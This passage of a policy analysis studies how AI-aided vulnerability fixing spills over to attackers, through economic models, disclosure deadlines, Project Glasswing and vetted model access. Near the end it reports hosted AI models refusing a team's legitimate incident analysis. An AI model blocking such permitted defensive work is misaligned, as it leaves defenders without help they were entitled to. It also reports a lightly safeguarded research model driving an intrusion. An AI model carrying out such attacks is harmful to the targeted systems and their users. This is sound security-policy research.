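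d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked this out for two firms. Each unit of research lowers a firm's own production cost by 1 and its rival's by a fraction θ. What a firm sells depends on a constant, minus twice its own cost, plus its rival's cost. One more unit of research therefore adds 2 − θ to the firm's own total and 2θ − 1 to the rival's. If θ is below 0.5, the rival loses more from facing a cheaper competitor than it gains from what it learns. If θ is above 0.5, the rival comes out ahead.

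Firms that plan their research together take this effect into account. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin restated in a 1990 erratum that these firms do more research than independent firms when spillovers are large, and less when spillovers are small. Defenders can't plan their research with attackers, so someone else has to account for the effect on attackers.

In 1989, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm has to do some research of its own to understand what others have found. Firms therefore invest in absorption capacity, and they invest more when there is more to learn. The same may be true of attackers. A framework like exploit_agent, which turns patches into exploits, is worth building only if vendors publish plenty of patches.

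### How much defence is best

The same kind of model works for defence. Suppose x units of effort prevent βx of harm, give attackers capability that does αsx of harm, and cost kx²/2. Each additional unit costs more than the last, as it would if defenders fixed the easiest problems first. The effort that is best for society is

x = (β − αs)/k

A defender who ignores the harm to others chooses an effort of β/k instead. If β, α and k are all 1 and s is 0.3, the best effort is 0.7, but this defender chooses 1. The extra 0.3 units prevent some harm, but less than the cost of the effort plus the attackers' gain, so society's net benefit falls from 0.245 to 0.2.

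The opposite failure occurs when defenders also ignore the protection they give others. A volunteer who fixes a widely used program protects millions of strangers and gets little in return. If a defender receives a share φ of the protection, it chooses φβ/k.

| Share of the protection the defender receives | Effort it chooses | Society's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.200 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.245 |
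| 40% | 0.4 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.120 |

With these numbers, a defender that receives less than 70% of the protection from its work does too little of it. More generally, a defender does too little whenever its work helps other people more than it harms them by aiding attackers. This is probably true of most open-source maintenance, so the help it gives attackers is a poor reason to cut its funding. A company that sells security tools and publishes attack code to advertise them is more likely to do too much.

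The formula still assumes that s doesn't depend on how much defenders do. If attackers instead invest in absorption as Cohen and Levinthal's firms do, so that s is proportional to x and equals 0.3 when x is 1, the best effort is 0.625. Although s is only 0.19 at that effort, the best effort is lower than with a constant s of 0.3, because each additional unit of defence also makes it worthwhile for attackers to get better at exploiting all the other units.

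### Attackers who hurry

Laws can push defenders to do more by making them pay for harm caused by weak security. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks how such liability should work alongside a defender-first window. In the paper's model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw for a breach. The window gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack can begin, and liability determines how hard the bank works during that time.

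Making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be best, even with a window. Full liability would make the bank weigh the whole loss against the cost of repairs, but an attacker who expects the bank to repair flaws quickly has a reason to search faster. Some of the bank's spending then only offsets the attacker's extra effort, and Gans finds that the additional spending can exceed the harm it prevents.

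A simpler race with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the software has one flaw, and searching twice as fast costs the attacker four times as much per month. The search ends when either side finds the flaw, and the attacker earns nothing if the bank finds it first. An attacker with no competition could search slowly and cheaply. If the bank finds the flaw at a monthly rate r, the attacker's most profitable search rate is √(r² + 0.3r) − r, where 0.3 reflects the size of the prize and the cost of searching.

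| Bank's average time to find the flaw | Attacker's average time, searching alone | Chance the attacker finds it first | The same chance if the attacker hadn't sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 10 months | 50% | 50% |
| 5 months | 8.6 months | 37% | 33% |
| 2.5 months | 7.7 months | 24% | 20% |

Suppose a breach costs $1 million, and the bank can cut its search time from ten months to five for $150,000. At either of the attacker's first two speeds, the faster search reduces the expected loss by about $170,000, so a bank with full liability pays for it. But the attacker expects this and speeds up. The expected loss then falls by only $132,000 from its original level, leaving the bank about $18,000 worse off than if both sides had stayed slow. If the bank were liable for only 80% of the loss, the faster search would save it at most $136,000, so it would not pay for the search and the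 attacker would have no reason to speed up.

The bank gives the attacker no information in this race, so s is zero. The attacker speeds up because it expects the bank to make repairs. An assessor who counted the extra effort as a defensive spillover would look for the wrong remedy, because an attacker who knew the bank had a powerful AI model would hurry even if the bank kept every fix secret.

Gans finds that the best level of liability never falls as the defender-first window gets longer, and that full liability is best once the window is long enough. But a longer window also delays everyone else who could use the AI model, so a shorter window with partial liability may be better overall. When AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes the best policy in more situations, though the best window doesn't necessarily get longer. These results apply when the bank has few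 flaws to begin with. They also concern a single bank, which doesn't face the volunteer's problem of protecting strangers for free.

A second paper by Gans, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), considers liability for the AI provider instead. If attackers and defenders pay the same price for AI, raising that price makes both buy less, without changing the attackers' success rate or profits. But compensating victims makes targets defend themselves less, because they expect compensation.

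A standard contest model illustrates the size of this effect. It assumes that an attack's chance of success equals the attacker's share of the total effort. If the attacker's prize equals the target's loss, attacks succeed half the time. If the provider covers half of that loss, attacks succeed two-thirds of the time, and the attacker's expected profit rises from 25% to 44% of the prize. A liability rule can therefore help attackers even if it gives them no new information.

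### Defence that falls short of deterrence

Attackers may also try harder because a target is moderately well protected. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) gives an example in which a breach is worth $100,000 to the attacker, each attempt costs $10,000, and the attacker can keep trying until one works. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the attacker spends about $11,000 on average. If better security cuts the chance to 20%, the attacker needs five attempts on average and spends $50,000, but still breaches the target and makes a profit. The attacker gives up only when the chance falls below 10%. The paper therefore finds that a defender can do best by investing just enough to make an attack unprofitable, because a smaller investment may provoke a large one from the attacker.

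Deterrence becomes harder as attacks get cheaper. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender first commits to how fast it will find and repair problems, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best to put all additional money into faster repair, which shortens each breach but doesn't prevent it. When attacks cost somewhat more, the defender should also invest in finding problems early. When they cost enough, existing defences deter the attacker without further spending. If AI lowers the cost of attacks, programmes such as Glasswing may need to shift some of their money from finding additional flaws to repair.

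### Deadlines that make vendors faster

Vendors also respond to incentives, including the prospect of a flaw being published. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor that decides when to release the patch. In the model, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, so the coordinator does better by shortening the secret period to speed up the patch.

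For example, suppose a vendor saves $1,000 for each day it postpones a patch, because its engineers can work on something else. While the flaw is secret, the risk that attackers find it costs users $3,000 a day, and the vendor bears $300 of that through lost business. The vendor has no financial reason to hurry, although each day of delay costs society more than it saves. Once the flaw is public, the users' risk rises to $50,000 a day and the vendor's share to $5,000, so the vendor will try to have the patch ready by the day of disclosure. Moving disclosure from day 90 to day 60 therefore brings the patch forward by a month. But if the vendor can't finish before day 45, disclosure on day 30 leaves users exposed without a patch for 15 days.

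Arora, Telang and Xu find that giving the vendor more time doesn't always produce a better patch. They also consider work-arounds, such as switching off the affected feature. If some users can protect themselves this way, the coordinator can disclose sooner and put more pressure on the vendor. This sometimes raises the total cost to society, because users who can't apply the work-around are worse off.

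Evidence suggests that disclosure makes vendors release patches faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to arrive at any given moment. An earlier version of the study estimated that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. *Vendors are Fixing Security Flaws Faster* (2022) reports figures from Google's Project Zero, which gives vendors 90 days to fix a bug before disclosing it. Vendors took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, and only one bug missed its deadline. Project Zero had no comparison group without a deadline, so vendors may have become faster for other reasons.

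Assessing disclosure with a fixed coefficient can therefore make it look worse than it is, because the assessor counts what attackers learn but not the weeks of exposure that a faster patch removes.

In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann models a hacker who chooses whether to search for a zero-day, and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search easily, because such a hacker would probably have attacked even without disclosure. As AI makes searching easier, disclosure becomes more likely to be the best policy in this model, provided that enough users install the updates.

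### When both sides invest more

AI may also let attackers and defenders increase their efforts together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who benefits when both sides do so. In their model of software flaws, a program has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. If the attacker puts in A units and the defender D, neither more than N, the expected number of zero-days is

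A × (N − D)/N

When the attacker and defender both put in little effort, they will usually find different flaws, so more effort from both gives the attacker more zero-days. When both put in a lot, the defender finds most of the flaws and few remain for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. The table assumes 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides. The last column adds a spillover that is not in their model. It assumes 0.15 further exploits for each flaw the defender finds and patches, which is the rough estimate from the Codex experiment.

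| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days | Zero-days plus exploits gained from patches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 18.75 | 22.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 75 | 18.75 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 15 |

The spillover makes the early phase worse for defenders and keeps the total from reaching zero. One condition Garfinkel and Dafoe give for their pattern is that an attack has almost no chance of succeeding where the defender has full coverage. A published patch doesn't meet this condition until users install it. The 15 exploits in the last row are still less dangerous than 15 zero-days, because they work only on computers without the update.

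The model assumes that developers introduce no new flaws while the search continues. Defenders reach the favourable end of the table only if they find flaws faster than developers add them. The model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defenders, since a flaw that both find doesn't count as a zero-day. The duplicate reports that Linux maintainers now receive fit this prediction. But the model has only one round, so it leaves out the head start an attacker gets by finding a shared flaw first.

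In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), defenders who start with an advantage may lose it as they invest more in AI. The paper compares how much one more unit of AI helps each side. Attackers can use AI to erode the value of the defenders' AI. With no defensive AI there is nothing to erode, but the more defenders have, the more each unit of attacking AI can undo.

### What a joint model would need

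To include these changes in behaviour, a model of the release decision would have to let attackers adjust their effort to what defenders publish, and let defenders take that into account when choosing how much to publish. If the model instead uses a fixed coefficient for how much defensive work helps attackers, the best choice is usually to publish everything or nothing, because each additional piece of work does as much good and as much harm as the last. If attackers put more effort into reading when there is more to read, the best policy may be to publish only some of the work.

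Suppose a defender does x units of work and publishes y of them. Each unit prevents 0.7 of harm even if it stays private, and a further 0.3 if other defenders can read it. Attackers gain 0.3y from each published unit, because a larger supply makes them invest more in using it. The net benefit to society is

0.7x − x²/2 + 0.3y − 0.3y²

The defender does best by doing 0.7 units of work and publishing 0.5. If the coefficient were fixed at 0.2, the defender should publish everything, and at 0.4 it should publish nothing. A vendor can decide whether to release a technical explanation, a test that triggers the flaw or working attack code with a patch, but it can't withhold part of a patch that users need.

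Some existing models include some of these changes in behaviour. *Noncooperative versus cooperative R&D with endogenous spillover rates* (Amir, Evstigneev and Wooders, 2003) determines how much research spills over within the model instead of fixing it in advance. Landolt and colleagues describe work by Choi and colleagues in which a vendor chooses both its security spending and its disclosure policy, and attackers can learn from what it discloses. In Landolt and colleagues' own game, neither side can choose how much effort to make. Commey's acquisition rates would also have to vary, because attackers who are falling behind have more reason to steal a model or buy access to one.

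The hardest part to specify is how attackers' effort responds to the number of fixes. If attackers invest in reading patches as firms invest in understanding research, s rises with the number of fixes. Mosk attributes the Glasswing results to attackers' limited capacity, which implies that s falls instead. But those results cover only the programme's first months, when attackers had little time to build tools for handling more fixes.

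## How access and disclosure rules change what reaches attackers

Attackers decide how much effort to put into reading fixes, but AI developers and defenders partly control what attackers can read, when it appears and which AI models they can use to read it. These choices vary with the release policy, so the spillover coefficient, s, probably does too. The welfare comparison so far has used the same s for every policy.

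### Where the defensive work goes

Under controlled access, a limited group of defenders uses the AI model to find and fix flaws. How much attackers learn depends on whose software it is. A bank that repairs its own internal systems publishes nothing, but a vendor or open-source project has to send the fix to its users, and attackers can get it the same way. Attackers can't use the restricted model to read the fix, so s stays low as long as the models they do have are much weaker. But the restricted model may find flaws that those weaker models would miss, which makes each fix more likely to reveal something new to attackers.

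A defender-first window works the same way until it closes. Then attackers can use the released model on every fix that some users haven't installed. If defenders publish fixes at a steady pace and systems take 62 days on average to install each one, the average system is missing 62 days' worth of fixes at any time. Defenders could hold back non-urgent fixes for the last 62 days of the window, which would cut this backlog to 37% of its usual size, but the flaws would stay open longer. s is likely to jump when the window closes, so a single value for the whole policy can be misleading.

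After an open release, many more defenders publish fixes, and attackers can use the same AI model to read them from the first day. Safeguards probably do little to stop this, because asking a model to explain a code change looks like ordinary programming. However, attackers can also use the model to find flaws, so they already know about more of the flaws that the fixes reveal.

Leaving out the spillover makes all four policies look better than they are. The last column of the table shows the size of this error if s is 0.2 under every policy.

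| Policy | What raises s | What lowers s | Welfare overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Fixes reveal flaws that attackers couldn't find | Attackers read fixes with weaker models | 0.210 |
| Defender-first window | Attackers get the model while many fixes are uninstalled | Attackers have weaker models until the window closes | 0.283 |
| Open weights with safeguards | Attackers read fixes with the released model | Attackers find many of the flaws themselves | 0.365 |
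| Open weights with few restrictions | Unskilled attackers also get help building exploits | Attackers find many of the flaws themselves | 0.361 |

If s is the same under open release and control, the omission therefore favours open release. It disadvantages open release only if s is at least about two-thirds higher under control. For example, control with an s of 0.2 loses as much welfare as safeguarded open release with an s of 0.12.

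### The same two numbers, opposite decisions

Suppose the spillover, s, is 0.4 under open release with safeguards and 0.2 under control. In the curved version of the welfare model, control scores −1.669 and open release −1.920, so control is better. Swapping the two values of s makes open release better, at −1.477 against −1.910 for control. An analyst who left out the spillover would choose open release in both cases.

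The values that favour control could arise if attackers struggled to read patches without the new AI model, because open release would give thousands of them a much better tool for doing so. With open release, many of the fixes would also come from volunteers who publish corrected code before users can install it. A developer that controls access can make defenders agree to an embargo before they get the model.

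The swapped values could arise if attackers already had a model that was good at reading patches but poor at finding flaws. Anthropic's tests suggest this is realistic, since weaker models could often reach a flaw once they had the patch. Under controlled access, these attackers would receive fixes for flaws they could never have found. Small organisations without the new model might also be slow to test and install the fixes, so defenders would gain less from each one. Under open release, those organisations would have more help, and attackers would learn less from each fix because they would already have found more flaws themselves. Those discoveries still do harm, but Commey counts them as attackers' own use of the model.

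A defender-first window of 1.72 years, the length used in the earlier comparison, beats both policies in either case. It scores −1.592 when s is 0.2 during the window and 0.4 afterwards. But few developers could keep attackers behind for that long. With the same values of s, a 24-week window, the length that did best in the release game with two flaws, would score −1.804, which is worse than permanent control. The window would have to last more than 13 months to do as well.

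### Restricted access and public fixes in Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing restricted access to an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, but not to the fixes that defenders made with it. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to search their own code and open-source software.

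Attackers had probably missed some of the flaws Mythos Preview found. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tests of the video software FFmpeg had run five million times. Fixes for such flaws reveal a lot to attackers, which raises s. But attackers couldn't use Mythos Preview to read the fixes, which lowers s.

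Maintainers patched few of the reported flaws quickly. The first progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22, estimated that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. By November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws of all severities in open-source software. The company had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629, or 12%.

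Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found even fewer fixes in the ledger where Anthropic records individual findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Garrity counted 217, or 0.6% of everything found. That is a harsh measure, because nobody has yet checked most of the findings. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the flaws the ledger shows as reported. The ledger may also be out of date, since it gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while the dashboard's total rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity (2026) had noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

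The partners' own results are harder to judge. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and fewer than half of those said how many they had patched.

Slow patching has limited both the protection Glasswing provides and how much attackers could learn from it. But it may also let attackers learn more from each fix, because they may be able to download better models by the time the fix comes out. In May, they couldn't download a model as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, but by November they could download GLM-5.3.

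Todd reports Garrity's finding of known attacks on only two of 300 flaws discovered by Anthropic or Glasswing members. At an s of 0.15, the rough estimate from the Codex experiment, fixes for 300 flaws would give capable attackers about 45 exploits. This doesn't prove that 0.15 is too high, because s measures what attackers could do, and they may not have tried. But if attackers ignore most flaws, each fix also prevents less harm than its severity rating suggests.

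### How Anthropic widened access

In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of defenders would probably need access to the best tools.

In August, Anthropic began letting customers of its Claude Security product use its strongest model, Mythos 5, to scan their code and suggest patches, but they couldn't give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access because a malicious user can't steer the model towards an attack. That is a good argument about direct dual use, but it doesn't apply to the spillover, because attackers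 learn from the patches themselves. The spillover from Claude Security is still likely to be small when customers repair private code that attackers never see.

In October, Anthropic opened its best models to more security professionals through three levels of vetted access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet "achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and offered free scans to open-source projects.

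### Embargoes and deadlines

An embargo keeps a flaw secret while the software's maintainers prepare a fix. The patch reveals as much as it would without an embargo, but attackers learn of the flaw later, when users can also start protecting themselves.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day limit on how long the company will wait to publish flaws it reports before January 1, 2027. For flaws reported from that date on, the company aims to publish serious ones after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.

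The shorter deadline could do harm if maintainers can't keep up. Suppose attackers would take a year on average to find a flaw themselves, but could exploit it within a day of publication, and its maintainer needs 60 days to write a patch. With a 90-day deadline, attackers know about the flaw for an average of about 5 days before the patch is ready. With a 30-day deadline, that average rises to about 30 days, or 18 if the maintainer gets an extension. During this time, s is very high, because attackers have the information and defenders have at best a workaround.

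Deadlines have made commercial vendors faster, but a volunteer with a long queue may have no time to spare. Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Poireault writes that Stenberg had analysed 34 of them, and that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Checking reports more carefully before sending them would leave maintainers more time for real flaws.

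Long embargoes and secrecy also have drawbacks. Garrity found 18 flaws that had already been patched by the time Anthropic reported them, so withholding them had not protected anyone from others who knew about them. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed Glasswing's disclosure policy in May, amid complaints that restricting access to the findings could disadvantage smaller organisations. Representative Josh Gottheimer had written to the company, saying that no contract should prevent anyone from warning others about urgent risks.

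### Withholding the details

Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. Without those details, a smaller share of attackers can build an exploit from the patch. The delay works best against attackers with little skill and weak tools. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, and an attacker with a model like that has little need for published details.

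Without the missing details, administrators may also be unable to tell whether their own systems are vulnerable, or why one update is more urgent than another. Researchers can't check a company's claims either. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier criticises Anthropic for asking the public to trust it while releasing so little.

Anthropic's ledger partly solves this problem by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code computed from its text. There is no practical way to work out the text from the code, but changing even one word would change the code. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the earlier record. Attackers learn little in the meantime, because Anthropic doesn't name the affected project in the ledger until the disclosure period ends. A hash doesn't prove that the finding is a real flaw, though, so outsiders have to wait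 for the details to judge its quality.

### Installing fixes faster

Installing patches faster increases the protection each fix provides and shortens the time in which attackers can use what they learn from it. This works even if attackers have the best AI models, so it is more reliable than trying to hide what a patch reveals.

However, updates can break things. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. Organisations therefore test updates before installing them, and whether the testing is worth the delay depends on how fast attackers are. Suppose an update has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a hospital a $2 million failure, and two weeks of testing would prevent it. Testing then saves $10,000 on average. If each day without the update adds $500 in expected losses from attacks, the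 two-week delay costs $7,000 and the hospital should test. If faster exploits raise the daily loss to $1,000, the delay costs $14,000 and the hospital should install the update immediately.

Faster testing would avoid some of this trade-off. Ee and Kraprayoon describe UPGRADE, a US government programme investing more than $40 million in automated tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One team is building simulated hospitals where engineers can test changes without putting patients at risk. Such projects cost far more than an embargo, and someone has to keep paying staff to run the tools.

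### Vetting people who want models, tools or data

Vetted access limits how many attackers can use a strong AI model to read fixes. Anthropic has three levels of access, based on applicants' work. Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, and is open to small hospitals and individual researchers with a good record. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, and the US government takes part in the reviews.

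The access levels differ greatly in what they allow. Todd reports Anthropic's results from a test of complex cyberattacks, in which the public version of the model refused at the first prompt every time. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Anyone who gets Red Team Access under false pretences therefore has nearly the full model, at least for the tasks in that test.

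Vetting gets harder as more defenders apply. If reviewers approved 300,000 organisations and one in every 10,000 was an attacker, 30 attackers would have access. Stricter reviews would reduce that number but delay honest applicants, who already wait several weeks for Red Team Access. Members also have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can watch for misuse, and some organisations may be unable to accept this condition.

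Developers can also vet access to tools and data. Anthropic offers qualifying security teams the software that its partners used to organise searches with Mythos Preview. Cisco, one of those partners, instead published the specification of its own system for anyone to use. Restricting the model doesn't stop attackers from using tools that partners publish. Researchers could keep test results private, as the DNA-screening team did, while publishing their general findings. Once attackers have equally good substitutes, vetting no longer helps and mainly inconveniences defenders.

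### Gold Eagle and other clearinghouses

A clearinghouse collects reports of flaws from many organisations, checks them and passes them to the people who can fix them. The United States started one called Gold Eagle in July 2026, following an executive order in June. The White House (2026) says Gold Eagle will reduce duplicate searches and give defenders a prioritised list of what to repair. According to Steptoe, a law firm, the order also directs the clearinghouse to coordinate the distribution of patches.

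Of a clearinghouse's tasks, coordinating when vendors publish fixes could reduce the spillover most. If several products contain the same flaw and one vendor publishes its fix early, attackers can use the fix to find the flaw and exploit it in the other products. A clearinghouse can get the vendors to publish together, and can warn power companies and hospitals to prepare for an urgent update. Sorting the reports first would also help maintainers spend their limited time on the flaws attackers are most likely to use.

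A clearinghouse also collects many unpatched flaws in one place. Anyone who stole the list could learn far more than from any single patch. The risk grows with the number of people who can see the list, but restricting access too much would defeat its purpose. Steptoe lists the director of the National Security Agency among the officials running the clearinghouse. The agency has expertise in software flaws, but it also collects foreign intelligence and may want some flaws to stay unpatched.

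It is too early to know whether Gold Eagle helps. The White House announced that the initiative had begun receiving and prioritising flaws, but gave no figures on repair times or attacks prevented. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* notes that the public can't use it and that how it will work is still unclear. Smaller companies outside its membership may get a fix only when it is published, at the same time as attackers.

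### When safeguards stop the defenders

Restrictions on an AI model can raise s by reducing what defenders achieve, even if attackers learn nothing more. In July 2026, for example, hosted models refused to analyse the Hugging Face team's evidence of the intrusion. The team switched to running GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which also meant it didn't have to send sensitive evidence to another company.

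OpenAI's research model, the main driver of the intrusion, had been running with reduced safeguards as part of a test, so the attacking side was less restricted than the defenders. Commey cautions that the incident doesn't show that ordinary hosted access caused the attack or that releasing more models would have prevented it. Hugging Face didn't name the companies whose models refused, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much difference GLM 5.2 made.

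The incident points to a cost missing from the welfare model. Commey's 13% friction applies to defenders under safeguarded open release but not under control. Applying the same 13% to control lowers its score from −1.459 to −1.592 before any spillover. If s is the same under both policies, control then overtakes open release when s reaches about 0.47, instead of 0.39.

Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted, self-hosted model ready for emergencies. Commey suggests that an AI company could lift some safeguards for an identified response team working on a specific incident. The team would work in an isolated system with secure logs, and the company would review its activity afterwards. An attacker might steal the team's login details, so the company would have to test for that before an emergency. Neither option requires releasing the model to the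 public.

### The cases for restriction and for broad access

Supporters of restriction argue that it gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. An unrestricted release would have let many people look for exploitable flaws at once, while maintainers were already struggling with known flaws. The spillover strengthens this argument when attackers need the new model to read fixes, and when defenders use the extra time to install them.

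Supporters of broad access reply that most defenders aren't in the first group to receive the model. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support temporary restrictions, point out that hospitals, utilities and ports often have old systems and few security staff. Giving the model to their software suppliers helps only if these organizations can use what the suppliers produce. Restrictions also make it harder for outsiders to verify a developer's claims and delay benefits unrelated to security. Once attackers have a substitute, these drawbacks may outweigh the remaining protection.

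Broad access has a similar problem, because a small hospital still needs staff and money to use a public model. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to help build tools for such organisations and send engineers to install them. Defenders would then gain more under either policy.

An AI company's preference for controlled access or open release is weak evidence about which policy is safer. Commey notes that controlled access protects a company's subscription income even if it doesn't delay any attackers. Open release can also be profitable, for example by making a model the industry standard, while other people bear the harm from misuse.

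### What a release review should report

Because s can vary by policy, a release review should give a range of s for each policy and show which values would change the ranking. For a defender-first window, it should give separate ranges for before and after the model becomes public.

A version of the Codex experiment could supply some of the evidence. Reviewers would give an AI agent the same programs with and without their patches, running it once on the new model and once on the best substitute available to attackers. Results with the new model would help estimate s under open release, and results with the substitute would help estimate it under control. Reviewers should choose patches for flaws that the new model found, since patches for easier flaws could make s look too low. They would also need to record how many users install each fix and estimate how many real attackers could use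 each model as well as the test agent does.

The ranking then depends on both values of s. This table uses Commey's baseline inputs and curved harm, without the added friction under control.

| s under controlled access | Control beats safeguarded open release when s under open release is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 |

Suppose a review estimates that s is between 0.1 and 0.3 under control and between 0.2 and 0.5 under open release. The ranking then changes at a value between 0.24 and 0.34, which is inside the range for open release, so these estimates don't show which policy is better. If further tests narrowed the range for open release, control would be better throughout a range of 0.35 to 0.5, and open release would be better throughout a range of 0.2 to 0.23.

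A real review would have to replace Commey's illustrative inputs with its own estimates and recalculate the table. Commey also recommends stating in advance what would reopen the decision, such as a new foreign model or a failure to deploy promised protections. A new downloadable model that is good at analyzing patches should be on that list, because it can raise the value of s under control even if the developer changes nothing.
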